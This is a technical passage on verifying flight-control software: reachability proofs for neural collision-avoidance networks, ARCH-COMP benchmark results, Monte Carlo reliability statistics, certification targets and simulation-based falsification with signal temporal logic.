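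Their method works backwards from collisions. They divided the collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million parts. For each part, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, ran the networks on those earlier states, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice in question. They repeated this until no states remained or the aircraft were beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet. In the latter case, an ordinary encounter could end in a collision.

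Bak and Tran rounded the state before passing it to the network, which kept the number of network runs finite. They first rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, and usually found a collision within a minute. When they replayed such encounters without rounding, the original networks also let the aircraft collide. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back.

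Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the controlled aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used finer rounding. This time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. It failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, where they found that the original networks led to a collision at 964.

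The successful proof covers only networks that receive rounded inputs, not the original networks. A designer could fly the rounded version, usually with a small loss of performance. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. At the highest closing speed, 2,400 feet per second, an intruder crosses the 1,000-foot danger circle in less than half a second, so it could pass through between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

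Random simulation was a poor substitute for the backward analysis. For aircraft at the same height, a batch of 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was also changing, about one batch in fourteen contained any. Across 150 million simulations at the same height, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward analysis found a collision at 882 feet per second.

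Bak and Tran also compared their method with the earlier HorizontalCAS analysis, which took 227 hours of processor time. At the same two fixed speeds, their method took 60.6 seconds of elapsed time with the larger ACAS Xu networks. These figures overstate the difference, because their machine had 128 virtual processors and could have used up to about two hours of processor time in that minute. Their model also left out the range of turn rates that Julian and Kochenderfer allowed.

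### The ARCH-COMP comparison

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of verification tools, with a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which four tools attempted twelve benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

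The table shows four of the aerospace cases. "Violated" means that the tool found a motion that breaks the requirement.

| Case and time covered | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, 2 s | 12 | Violated, 6.8 s | Violated, 6.1 s | Violated, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 12 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Inconclusive |
| Attitude control, 3 s | 6 | Proved, 5.2 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 7.2 s |
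| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | 4 | Inconclusive | No result listed | Inconclusive |

Of these, the immrax team reported only the attitude case, for which the results table lists a violation but the text describes a proof. The tool also assumes that the network acts continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so its result applies to a slightly different closed loop.

The airplane case provides little evidence about real airplanes because its mass, moments of inertia and gravity are all set to 1, and the network commands forces and moments directly, with no aerodynamics or control surfaces. It mainly shows that the tools can confirm a violation in a model with twelve states.

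The quadrotor result is more impressive. The network has three layers of 64 neurons and must bring the aircraft to a target height and hold it there. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts to verify this. JuliaReach succeeded only on a starting set with sides a hundred times shorter and a volume a trillion times smaller.

No tool solved the docking case, although its plant is linear and has only four states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. The starting set adds to the difficulty because in its worst corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so even a slight over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach completed the proof when the range of starting velocities was halved.

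The VerticalCAS case starts with the aircraft about 130 feet above the intruder and descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet from the intruder vertically for the next ten seconds. The requirement covers every response the pilot might choose, but the tools that attempted the case were run with a fixed rule for choosing the response. With an intermediate response, they proved the two slower descents safe and found violations in the other two. With the response that brought the aircraft closest to the intruder, only the slowest descent met the requirement.

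The networks could not have prevented the failures at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, because an aircraft starting 129 feet above the intruder comes within 100 feet of it after two seconds even if it immediately applies the strongest permitted upward acceleration. These violations are not collisions, since the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation. The descent at 22.5 feet per second is more informative for a certifier because its outcome depends on how the pilot responds.

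The twelve benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and the set of solved cases hardly changed. The clearest progress was in speed, mostly in JuliaReach. How a network is trained can matter more than the choice of tool. CORA took 412 seconds on a robot navigation case with a conventionally trained controller, and 2.3 seconds with one trained to tolerate uncertainty in the state.

Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool, CLIPPER, on discrete-time versions of cases from the 2025 edition. Like other box-based tools, it normally computes a new box at each step. When this fails, it expresses later states as linear functions of the starting state, which preserves relations across time steps. It also splits sets where the bounds are too loose. CLIPPER solved ten of twelve instances. In four of those ten, the requirement does not hold, and "solved" there means only that the tool computed a reachable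 set. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five other tools compared solved the quadrotor or docking cases. CORA's continuous-time proof for the quadrotor does not contradict this, because changing the time model can alter both the closed loop and the difficulty of the analysis.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, certified three docking controllers of a different kind, which divide the states into cells and output one fixed command in each, so the analysis needs no bounds on neurons. When the reachable set touched an unsafe state, a program searched backwards for an earlier command that would have avoided it and changed the command only in the cells concerned. For the docking controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, the program changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

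### Why large networks are difficult

The ARCH-COMP networks have at most a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues cite the standard result that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every network.

A ReLU network is linear once the analyst knows which neurons are on, so the difficulty is the number of on-off combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

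A method might avoid most of these combinations, but probably not for every network, because ReLU networks can encode the Boolean satisfiability problem, for which no known method is always fast. The problem asks whether some choice of true and false inputs satisfies a set of conditions. With 0 for false and 1 for true, the expression 1 − relu(1 − x − y − z) is 1 if at least one input is true and 0 if all are false. Replacing x with 1 − x changes "x is true" to "x is false" in the condition. A network can check thousands of such conditions together. Also requiring x − relu(2x − 1) to be zero restricts each input between 0 and 1 to those two values.

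Practical networks are usually much easier to analyze than this worst case. Over a small set of states, simple bounds often show that most neurons are always on or always off. Bak and Tran's approach also works for controllers with few inputs. The computation it needs depends on the number of rounded states and hardly at all on the number of neurons. Because the number of rounded states grows exponentially with the number of state variables, the approach suits a collision-avoidance system with five continuous inputs better than a flight controller with twelve.

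The closed loop makes verification harder because the network runs again in every control period. In an ARCH-COMP case where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. Only CORA verified this case, and only for a starting set reduced to 40% of its original size in each direction.

### Beyond a fixed time horizon

The aerospace cases cover 2 to 40 seconds, but a flight may last hours. An invariant set, which the closed-loop system never leaves once inside, removes this time limit. Kresse and colleagues test for one by comparing reachable sets at successive steps. If the reachable set at one step lies inside the reachable set at the previous step, and no trajectory has reached an unsafe state so far, the controller is safe for all time.

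The range from 8 to 10 degrees per second is not an invariant set for the roll-rate controller, because the roll rate falls below 8 in the first step. The larger range of −10 to 10 is invariant, since the exact calculation gives −7.5 to 7.5 after one step, which lies inside the starting range. Zonotopes give −8.25 to 8.25, so they also prove that a roll rate starting within 10 degrees per second always stays within that limit. Intervals cannot prove this because they give −10.5 to 10.5, which extends beyond the starting range.

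The zonotope proof also holds for any sequence of pilot commands that each adds at most 5 degrees of aileron in either direction. Such commands raise the bound after one step from 8.25 to 9.75, which is still below 10.

This argument applies only if the closed loop follows the same rule at every step, and it does not guarantee that an invariant set will be found. Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with switching, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case.

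### Rounding errors and camera inputs

Rounding can undermine a reachability proof as it can an SOS certificate. If the true upper bound is 7.8 and the tool rounds it down to 7.7999999, the computed set omits a few possible states and the method is no longer sound. Interval arithmetic prevents this when every lower bound is rounded down and every upper bound up. Bak and Tran say that network verifiers can lose soundness through floating-point errors, and that their own method avoids this because it only runs the networks. But the method still uses linear programs to compute earlier states, and they report taking care to avoid numerical problems at the edges of the sets.

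The flight computer also rounds, so the order of its operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A flight computer that adds a neuron's inputs in a different order from the verifier may therefore get a slightly different output from the same weights. This hardly matters when the proof has a comfortable margin, but it can matter for a system like ACAS Xu, where a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can change the advisory from a left turn to a right turn.

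A camera causes a more basic problem. No equation gives all the images it might produce at a particular position, in every light and weather, so the first step of the calculation has no set of inputs to work with. A taxiing benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* replaces the camera with an image-generating network, so any proof covers only the images that network can generate.

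### When the weights change in flight

Reachability analysis can handle changing weights in two ways. The engineer can treat the weights as uncertain values within a set, or add them to the state and include their update rule in the dynamics.

If u = −kp replaces the network controlling the roll plant and projection keeps k between 0.4 and 0.6, each step multiplies the roll rate p by 0.9 − 0.3k, which lies between 0.72 and 0.78. A roll rate that starts between 8 and 10 is between 5.76 and 7.8 after one step and below 0.84 after ten.

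The analysis must let k take a new value at every step. Zonotopes and Taylor models also allow k to be represented by one shared number throughout, which can give tighter bounds, but the resulting proof covers only the constant gains in the range and so repeats the frozen-time error.

An analysis that allows any change within the limits works for every adaptation rule, but it cannot prove the safety of an aircraft that needs adaptation to remain safe. The same is true of a common Lyapunov function.

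Adding the weights to the state avoids that restriction because the analysis then uses the adaptation rule. Suppose k starts at 0.5 and the rule adds 0.003p² at each step, which corresponds to γ = 0.03 with the reference model at rest. With p = 9 + s, the next gain is

k = 0.743 + 0.054s + 0.003s²

A faster roll therefore leads to a higher gain. A Taylor model keeps this relation, whereas a box keeps only the range from 0.692 to 0.8. The next step with a box therefore includes the fastest roll together with the lowest gain, a combination that cannot occur.

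The number of states is the main obstacle to reachability analysis of adaptive networks. The ARCH-COMP quadrotor's network has 9,347 weights and biases, so adapting all of them would raise the number of states from 12 to 9,359. Each weight also multiplies a neuron's output, which makes the closed loop nonlinear even when the plant is linear.

The ARCH-COMP controllers and the collision-avoidance networks all have fixed weights after training, so their results give no direct evidence of how well these tools would handle a controller that learns in flight. A law that adapts two or three gains within narrow limits would be a more realistic first test than a complete network.

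## Monte Carlo campaigns and failures of one in a billion

In a Monte Carlo campaign, engineers run a detailed simulation thousands of times, drawing random values for whatever they are unsure of, and count the flights that fail. This tests only a sample of the possible cases. The method needs no Lyapunov function or bounds on a network, so it works for any control law. It produces an estimated probability of failure with a confidence interval.

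### Setting up a campaign

Engineers call the random variation between runs dispersion. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, describe dispersion campaigns for the Ares I, a NASA rocket meant to carry the Orion spacecraft. They first sort the uncertain quantities by when their true values become known. An engine's exact performance is unknown during design, but a test firing measures it before launch. Most of the wind and temperature variation becomes known on launch day. Others, such as the change in the wind since the last measurement, stay unknown in flight.

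Drawing everything at random in every run would mix good rockets with bad ones. A heavy, slow rocket could then have a much lower success rate than the mixture, even if the mixture reached 99.865%. Hanson and Beard therefore define several fixed versions of the vehicle, including a heavy, slow one and a light, fast one, and run a separate campaign on each. In each campaign, only the quantities that remain unknown in flight vary at random. Their examples use about 2,000 simulated flights per campaign, and the Ares I team took hundreds of output values from them.

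Some of the quantities that matter most to flight control, including the pitching-moment coefficient, the bending frequencies and the sloshing of the fuel, fit this scheme badly because each has a true value that hardly changes from flight to flight but isn't known exactly. Hanson and Beard leave these in the random draw, because the control system responds nonlinearly to combinations of them and a separate campaign for each combination would take too many runs. This makes the failure count harder to interpret. If one run in a thousand fails, it may mean that one flight in a thousand will fail, or that there is one chance in a thousand that every flight will. Hanson and Beard advise also testing such parameters one at a time, to check that the design still works if a sensitive one has an unfavorable value.

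### From a count to a claim

If 5 of 2,000 simulated flights fail, the estimated failure probability is 0.25%. But a design that fails 0.463% of the time would still produce five or fewer failures in one in ten such campaigns. The engineer can therefore claim with 90% confidence only that the failure probability is below 0.463%.

The calculation is simplest when nothing fails. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the engineer needs this chance to be no more than 1 − C, which gives

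N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Engineers often use p = 0.0027, the share of a normal distribution that lies more than three standard deviations from its mean. The formula gives 852 runs at 90% confidence and 1,109 at 95%. If one run fails, 90% confidence requires 1,440 runs in total, and if two fail, 1,970.

Small campaigns reject many good designs. A design with a true failure probability of 0.20% meets a requirement of 0.27%, but a test that allows two failures in 2,000 runs will reject it about 75% of the time. Allowing 44 failures in 20,000 runs lowers the chance of rejection to about 25%.

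The formula holds for any distribution of results. For example, the highest structural load in 1,705 runs exceeds the true 99.865% level with 90% confidence. This advantage disappears when the requirement is far too strict for the number of runs. For a failure probability of one in a million and only 2,000 runs, Hanson and Beard suggest fitting a curve to the results and extrapolating, but they warn that the uncertainty will be significant.

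### Three billion hours in 125 days

When p is very small, the formula at 95% confidence is close to N = 3/p. To show a failure rate below one in a billion per flight hour, an engineer needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

Flight testing cannot reach 3 billion hours, but simulation can. If 10,000 processors each simulate flight at 100 times real time, they complete a million flight hours every hour and reach 3 billion in about 125 days, at a cost a large company could afford.

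Such a campaign would show that the simulated aircraft rarely fails in the simulated weather. The real aircraft's failure rate depends on how well the distributions and the model match reality in their extremes. Suppose the aircraft meets one independent gust an hour and loses control only if the gust is more than six standard deviations above average. If gusts follow a normal distribution, the aircraft loses control about once in a billion hours. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the engineers think, it loses control 25 times as often.

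A longer weather record could correct that mistake, but rarer causes may never appear in the record. If once in a million flight hours the aircraft crosses another aircraft's wake at the worst angle and loses control, the failure rate is a thousand times the limit. A record of 100,000 flight hours has only about a 10% chance of containing such an encounter, so the engineers would probably leave it out of their distribution.

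Errors in the model have the same effect. The roll plant with its two lags is unstable at every constant gain above 12, but a simulation without the lags would show no instability at a gain of 20, even if it ran for 3 billion hours or more. The validation of the F/A-18's original control law included Monte Carlo simulation and still missed the falling leaf. Hanson and Beard write that unless the system and its uncertainties are modelled correctly, more runs only produce "incorrect statistics".

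### What "extremely improbable" means

Certification does not require anyone to observe 3 billion hours. The FAA's current circular on system design, issued in August 2024, defines an extremely improbable failure condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. The matching figure, an average of one in a billion per flight hour, is a guideline, and the FAA accepts a calculated value up to about three times higher.

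The FAA traces the one-in-a-billion figure to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so it set a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. Checking the total for every design would have been laborious, so the authority assumed that an airplane had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, repeat a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

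Engineers arrive at probabilities this small by multiplying the probabilities of independent failures. If each of two independent actuator channels fails once in 100,000 hours, both fail during the same one-hour flight about once in 10 billion flights. Service records can support the failure rate for each channel, and physically separating the channels supports the assumption that they fail independently. But the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient, and it will not accept the calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

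This method does not work for mistakes in software. Two identical computers running the same faulty control law make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second computer gives no protection against it. New code also has no service record, so the FAA relies on development assurance instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, on the grounds that the available methods gave no results "in which confidence can be placed".

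A failure rate is meaningful for software even though code does not wear out and a given input in a given internal state always produces the same result. The weather and the pilot supply the inputs more or less at random, so a fault causes failures at random times. The dispute is over whether anyone can measure this rate.

### The case against measuring it

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot establish a software failure rate as low as one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000.

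Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how much reliability would improve if engineers repaired faults as they found them. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

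Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows so much. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and the remaining ones cause failures less often and are harder to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out requires another long period without failures.

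Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote. This helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. If each of three versions failed once in a million executions and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

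Testing cannot justify the assumption of independence for very reliable programs. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing a single version to the same standard.

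### The replies

The argument from testing time has weakened the most. Butler and Finelli considered running tests faster than real time, but expected flight software to use most of a computer's capacity, leaving little room to speed it up. At 100 times real time, their 114 years of testing would take about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They say the main doubts are then about other things, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the test oracle, the program that judges each response, can recognise a wrong one. Recognising a wrong response is especially hard with an adaptive law.

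They also object to reading the 1993 paper as setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. They say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practically in every case.

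One way to claim more than the test hours alone allow is to count other evidence. Suppose that careful development and a checked proof make an engineer 90% sure that a control law contains no dangerous fault at all. Conservative Bayesian inference uses that one number and assumes the worst about everything else. If there is a fault, the worst case after T failure-free hours is one that causes a failure about once every T hours, since a more frequent fault would probably have appeared and a rarer one would do less harm. If θ is the prior probability that there is no fault, the expected failure rate is then at most

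(1 − θ) / (2.72 θ T)

If the prior probability θ that the software never fails is 0.9, about 41 million failure-free hours bring the expected failure rate down to one in a billion per hour. This is a somewhat different claim from a 95% confidence bound, but it takes about a seventieth of the testing.

The weak point is θ, because the test needs 368 million hours if the engineer should have been only 50% sure. The stability and reachability proofs are natural evidence for a high θ, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The coding mistake in the proof for a vertical take-off aircraft showed that this does happen.

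Doubt about the model limits the result in the same way. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that engineers can rarely gather enough evidence to remove all doubt about a reliability claim. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the aerodynamic model is wrong in a way that makes the real aircraft fail once in 1,000 hours. That possibility adds one in 10 million per hour to the expected failure rate, a hundred times the limit. Reducing it requires evidence about the real aircraft, because more simulated hours would contain the same error.

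The other reply is to design the system so that nothing as complicated as an adaptive law has to be that reliable. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that reliability can be analysed accurately only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. For example, a simple monitor could watch the adaptive law and switch to a fixed law when it misbehaves. If the adaptive law misbehaves once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to recover once in 100,000 such events, the combination fails once in a billion hours. Simulation could test both figures, with about 30,000 failure-free hours for the adaptive law and 300,000 successful recoveries for the monitor and backup.

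But the recoveries must start from realistic failures of the adaptive law. Wing damage that defeats it may well defeat the backup too, and a test that switches off a healthy adaptive law in calm air would miss this. Whether the two fail independently is easier to test here because the events are less rare. The question of independence is not settled for software in general, and Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues write in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* that there is still controversy about how much diverse software helps.

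### Reaching rare failures with fewer runs

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, nearly all runs are uneventful flights. Importance sampling makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. In the gust example, the engineer centres the bell curve six standard deviations above the original average, so about half of the simulated flights fail. Each failure is weighted by the gust's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the shifted one. At exactly six standard deviations, this weight is about 15 in a billion. Averaging the weights over 1,000 runs, with safe flights counted as zero, estimates the failure probability of one in a billion to within about 8%. Plain simulation would need about 150 billion runs for the same accuracy.

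The engineer has to know where to move the distribution. Suppose the aircraft also loses control in gusts more than five standard deviations below average. Such gusts occur about 290 times in a billion hours, but the moved distribution almost never produces one. The estimate would still be one in a billion, give or take 8%. The error estimate doesn't grow because it measures only the scatter among the failures the runs found. The engineer can first run a directed search for other failures, though it isn't guaranteed to find them all.

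Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. The computer runs 1,000 flights with the ordinary distributions and ranks them by a score such as peak roll rate. It keeps the worst 100 and makes small random changes to their gusts and parameters to generate 900 new flights. It accepts only changes that keep the score above that of the hundredth-worst flight and follow the original distributions. The new set represents the worst tenth of flights, and its own worst 100 start the next step. Each step multiplies the probability by 0.1, so nine steps reach one in a billion. With 1,000 flights in the first step and 900 in each of the other eight, the total is 8,200 runs. The error would be about 28% if the flights at each step were independent, but it is larger in practice because each new flight resembles the one it came from.

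The score guides the method's search, so the method can miss a failure that gives no warning in the score. Suppose one combination of airspeed and fuel load makes the aircraft uncontrollable and occurs in one flight out of 100,000, while flights with neighbouring combinations look ordinary. The first 1,000 runs have a 1% chance of including such a flight. If they don't, the later steps start from flights with high roll rates and move away from them only gradually, so they may never come near the dangerous combination. The estimated failure probability could then be one in a billion when the true probability is 10,000 times higher.

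With adaptive laws, it is easy to choose a bad score for ranking flights in subset simulation. When a constant disturbance made the roll-rate law's gain drift upwards, the tracking error shrank, so ranking by tracking error would discard such a flight as one of the safest. Including the gain in the score would keep the flight in the simulation.

### What adaptation adds

Engineers testing an adaptive law have to sample flight histories as well as flight conditions, because the gain depends on earlier events. With a frozen network or a gain table without internal memory, an hour of flight that starts from trim is a fair sample of any other hour in the same conditions.

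In the damaged roll plant with both lags, no limit on the gain and slow adaptation (γ = 0.1), a bent flap adds 3 degrees per second of roll rate every second. If k starts at 2/3, it reaches about 10.6 after an hour, and the closed loop is still stable. After about 88 minutes k passes 12, and the roll begins to oscillate with growing amplitude. A campaign of one-hour flights that all start with k = 2/3 would never show this failure, even over 3 billion hours, although every two-hour flight with the bent flap would.

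The sample-size formula assumes that runs are independent. Successive hours of one flight are not independent, because each starts with the gains left by the previous hour. The independent unit is the whole flight if the computer resets its gains before take-off, or the aircraft's whole service life if it stores them between flights. At 60,000 hours per life, 3 billion hours amount to 50,000 lives. The same 10,000 processors could still finish in 125 days, with each simulating five lives in turn. However, 50,000 histories would cover few of the possible sequences of weather, damage and repairs.

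An average failure rate also doesn't show when failures are most likely. With no failures in 50,000 lives, the engineer can claim an average rate below one in a billion per hour, but all of the remaining risk might fall in the last 600 hours of each life, at one in 10 million per hour. Butler and Finelli note that a failure probability that changes with time makes testing even harder. Testers must estimate it separately for each point in the mission and start the system in a random state suited to that point, which for an adaptive law includes the gains.

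Engineers could obtain such states by simulating long histories, saving the complete state at intervals and starting shorter runs from the saved states. A dangerous gain that only a rare history produces would still be rare among the saved states. If projection confines the gains to a narrow range, engineers can instead start runs from gains throughout that range, including its edges, and judge the law by the worst result rather than the average. They then don't need to know how likely each gain is, but they still test only the starting gains they choose.

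## Searching simulations for violated requirements

Falsification searches for a simulated flight that violates a stated requirement, whereas most runs in a Monte Carlo campaign are uneventful. After each run, a program calculates how close the flight came to a violation and uses the result to choose the next run. The requirement must therefore be precise enough for a computer to score a flight against it.

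### Turning a requirement into a number

Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time. Suppose the pilot commands a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, and there are two requirements:

- The roll rate never exceeds 12 degrees per second for 10 seconds.
- Within 2 seconds, the roll rate settles to within 1 degree per second of the commanded 10.

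In STL, the rate limit and the settling requirement become

always[0, 10] (12 − |p| ≥ 0)

eventually[0, 2] always[0, 8] (1 − |p − 10| ≥ 0)

The English version of the settling requirement doesn't specify how long the roll rate must stay settled. The formula needs a duration, which here is 8 seconds.

The robustness value measures the margin by which a flight meets a requirement (positive) or breaks it (negative). At each instant, the margin is the left-hand side of the inequality. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

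Suppose the roll rate is 0, 11.4, 10.7 and 9.8 at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and 10 after that. The peak of 11.4 gives the rate limit a robustness value of +0.6. For the settling requirement, the worst margin over an 8-second window is −9 if the window starts at 0 seconds, −0.4 if it starts at 1 second and +0.3 if it starts at 2 seconds. The "eventually" operator takes the highest of these, so the requirement's robustness value is +0.3. If the aircraft responds more slowly and reaches the same peak a second later, the rate limit's value is still +0.6, but the settling requirement's value drops to −0.4. A real check would use much finer time steps to avoid missing a peak between samples.

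### Driving the number below zero

An optimiser changes the simulated conditions to lower the robustness value. With the fixed gain of 2/3 and a command of 10, the roll rate climbs towards 30/(2 − a), so the robustness value for the rate limit is very close to 12 − 30/(2 − a). For an undamaged aircraft with a = −1, the value is +2.0. Raising a to −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 gives +1.3, +0.5 and −0.5, so the fourth simulation violates the requirement.

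Testing one parameter at a time can miss violations caused by a combination of changes. At a = −1, a disturbance that adds 3 degrees per second of roll rate every second leaves a margin of 1.0. Raising a to −0.7 without the disturbance leaves a margin of 0.9. With both changes the margin is −0.2, which violates the requirement.

A real search may also vary the pilot's commands, the winds and when an actuator fails. A wind history has a value at every instant, so engineers usually specify the wind's strength at a few points in time and interpolate between them. The search can then find only violations that these interpolated winds can produce.

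### What the search methods need

Simulated annealing makes a random change to the conditions and keeps it if the robustness value falls. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that raise the value, which helps it escape local minima. It needs only this value, but it stalls where small changes don't affect it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) add in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that such methods ignore the sequential structure of the problem. The optimiser treats a flight as one list of numbers and doesn't use the fact that early events affect later ones.

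Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to the results so far to predict the robustness value at untried conditions and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the next simulation where the predicted value is low or the uncertainty is high. The method suits slow simulators, but standard Gaussian processes work poorly with many parameters, and refitting them takes longer as results accumulate.

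A surrogate model is a fast approximation of the simulator. The program searches the surrogate for an input that violates a requirement, runs that input on the real simulator, and refits the surrogate if the violation doesn't appear there. This method is useful when one simulation takes hours, but it stops making progress if the surrogate is too simple to reproduce the failure.

Reinforcement learning chooses disturbances step by step during the flight, so it can use the sequential structure. It often needs many training runs, and it learns slowly if the only reward comes at the end of the flight. Published simulation counts can omit these training runs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that the most successful tool in a 2019 competition needed a single simulation on some problems, but only after training.

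That competition is the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison that also covers reachability tools. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which eight tools took part. Each tool had ten runs per requirement and usually up to 1,500 simulations per run.

One requirement was that a car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds. With constrained throttle and brake inputs, random sampling never found a violation, and neither did one of the annealing tools or one of the surrogate tools. Bayesian optimisation found one in five runs, although it had to cover all the car's requirements with 1,500 simulations. A reinforcement-learning tool succeeded in all ten runs, after 31 simulations on average. A tool that uses a large language model to generate test inputs succeeded on its first simulation every time. Its prompt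 included the signal names, which make full throttle with no braking an obvious input to try. Signal names might not suggest which inputs would expose an unfamiliar failure of an adaptive law.

Khandait and colleagues declared no winner, because each tool did better on some problems than on others. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tests another language-model tool on the 2025 benchmarks, limiting each run to 100 simulations to save money.

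### Mixed units

Suppose the roll rate must stay below 12 degrees per second and the altitude above zero feet. The requirement's robustness value is the smaller of the two margins. At 3,600 feet, the altitude margin is 3,600 and the roll-rate margin is at most 12, so the value depends only on the roll rate. The optimiser can't lower the value by bringing the aircraft closer to the ground until the aircraft is only a few feet up.

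Dividing each margin by a typical range for that signal reduces the problem, but the engineer has to choose the ranges. The scaling never changes whether a flight passes, but it can change which flights the search tries. The tool ForeSee avoids comparing the margins by choosing one part of the requirement at a time to score numerically and treating the other parts as true or false.

Another ARCH-COMP requirement combines engine speed, with values in the thousands, and road speed, with values in the tens. With constrained inputs, random sampling and ForeSee both found a violation in all ten runs, after an average of 472 and 252 simulations respectively. Bayesian optimisation found one in only six runs, and one surrogate tool did so in only four. Mixed units may not be the only reason, but a badly scaled score can make a guided search perform worse than random sampling.

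### The F-16 ground-collision benchmark

*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents a simulation of an F-16 that recovers automatically from a dive. The aircraft waits briefly, rolls until its wings are level, and pulls up at 5 g until its nose is above the horizon. The model has 16 state variables: 12 for the aircraft's motion, 1 for engine lag and 3 for the controller. The main requirement is that altitude never fall below zero.

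The real F-16 system had saved seven lives by the start of 2018, but the benchmark has no connection with that system's code. The benchmark also leaves out sensor and actuator models, and its controller uses gains from a single trim point.

In ARCH-COMP, the search varies only the starting angles. The roll angle lies between 36 and 51 degrees, the nose points 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon, and the heading varies by 45 degrees. Four entries in the 2026 results found a crash within 15 seconds in all ten of their runs, using about 46 to 389 simulations on average. The organisers' checking program does not yet support this model, so nobody has independently confirmed the crashes.

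For most of the other models, the organisers checked that each reported input was legal and broke the requirement. Some reported violations failed the check because the tool had sampled the signals only at widely spaced times. Others failed because of rounding. For example, a throttle angle had to be below 61.2 degrees, but the results file rounded a slightly smaller value up to exactly 61.2.

### Adaptive stress testing

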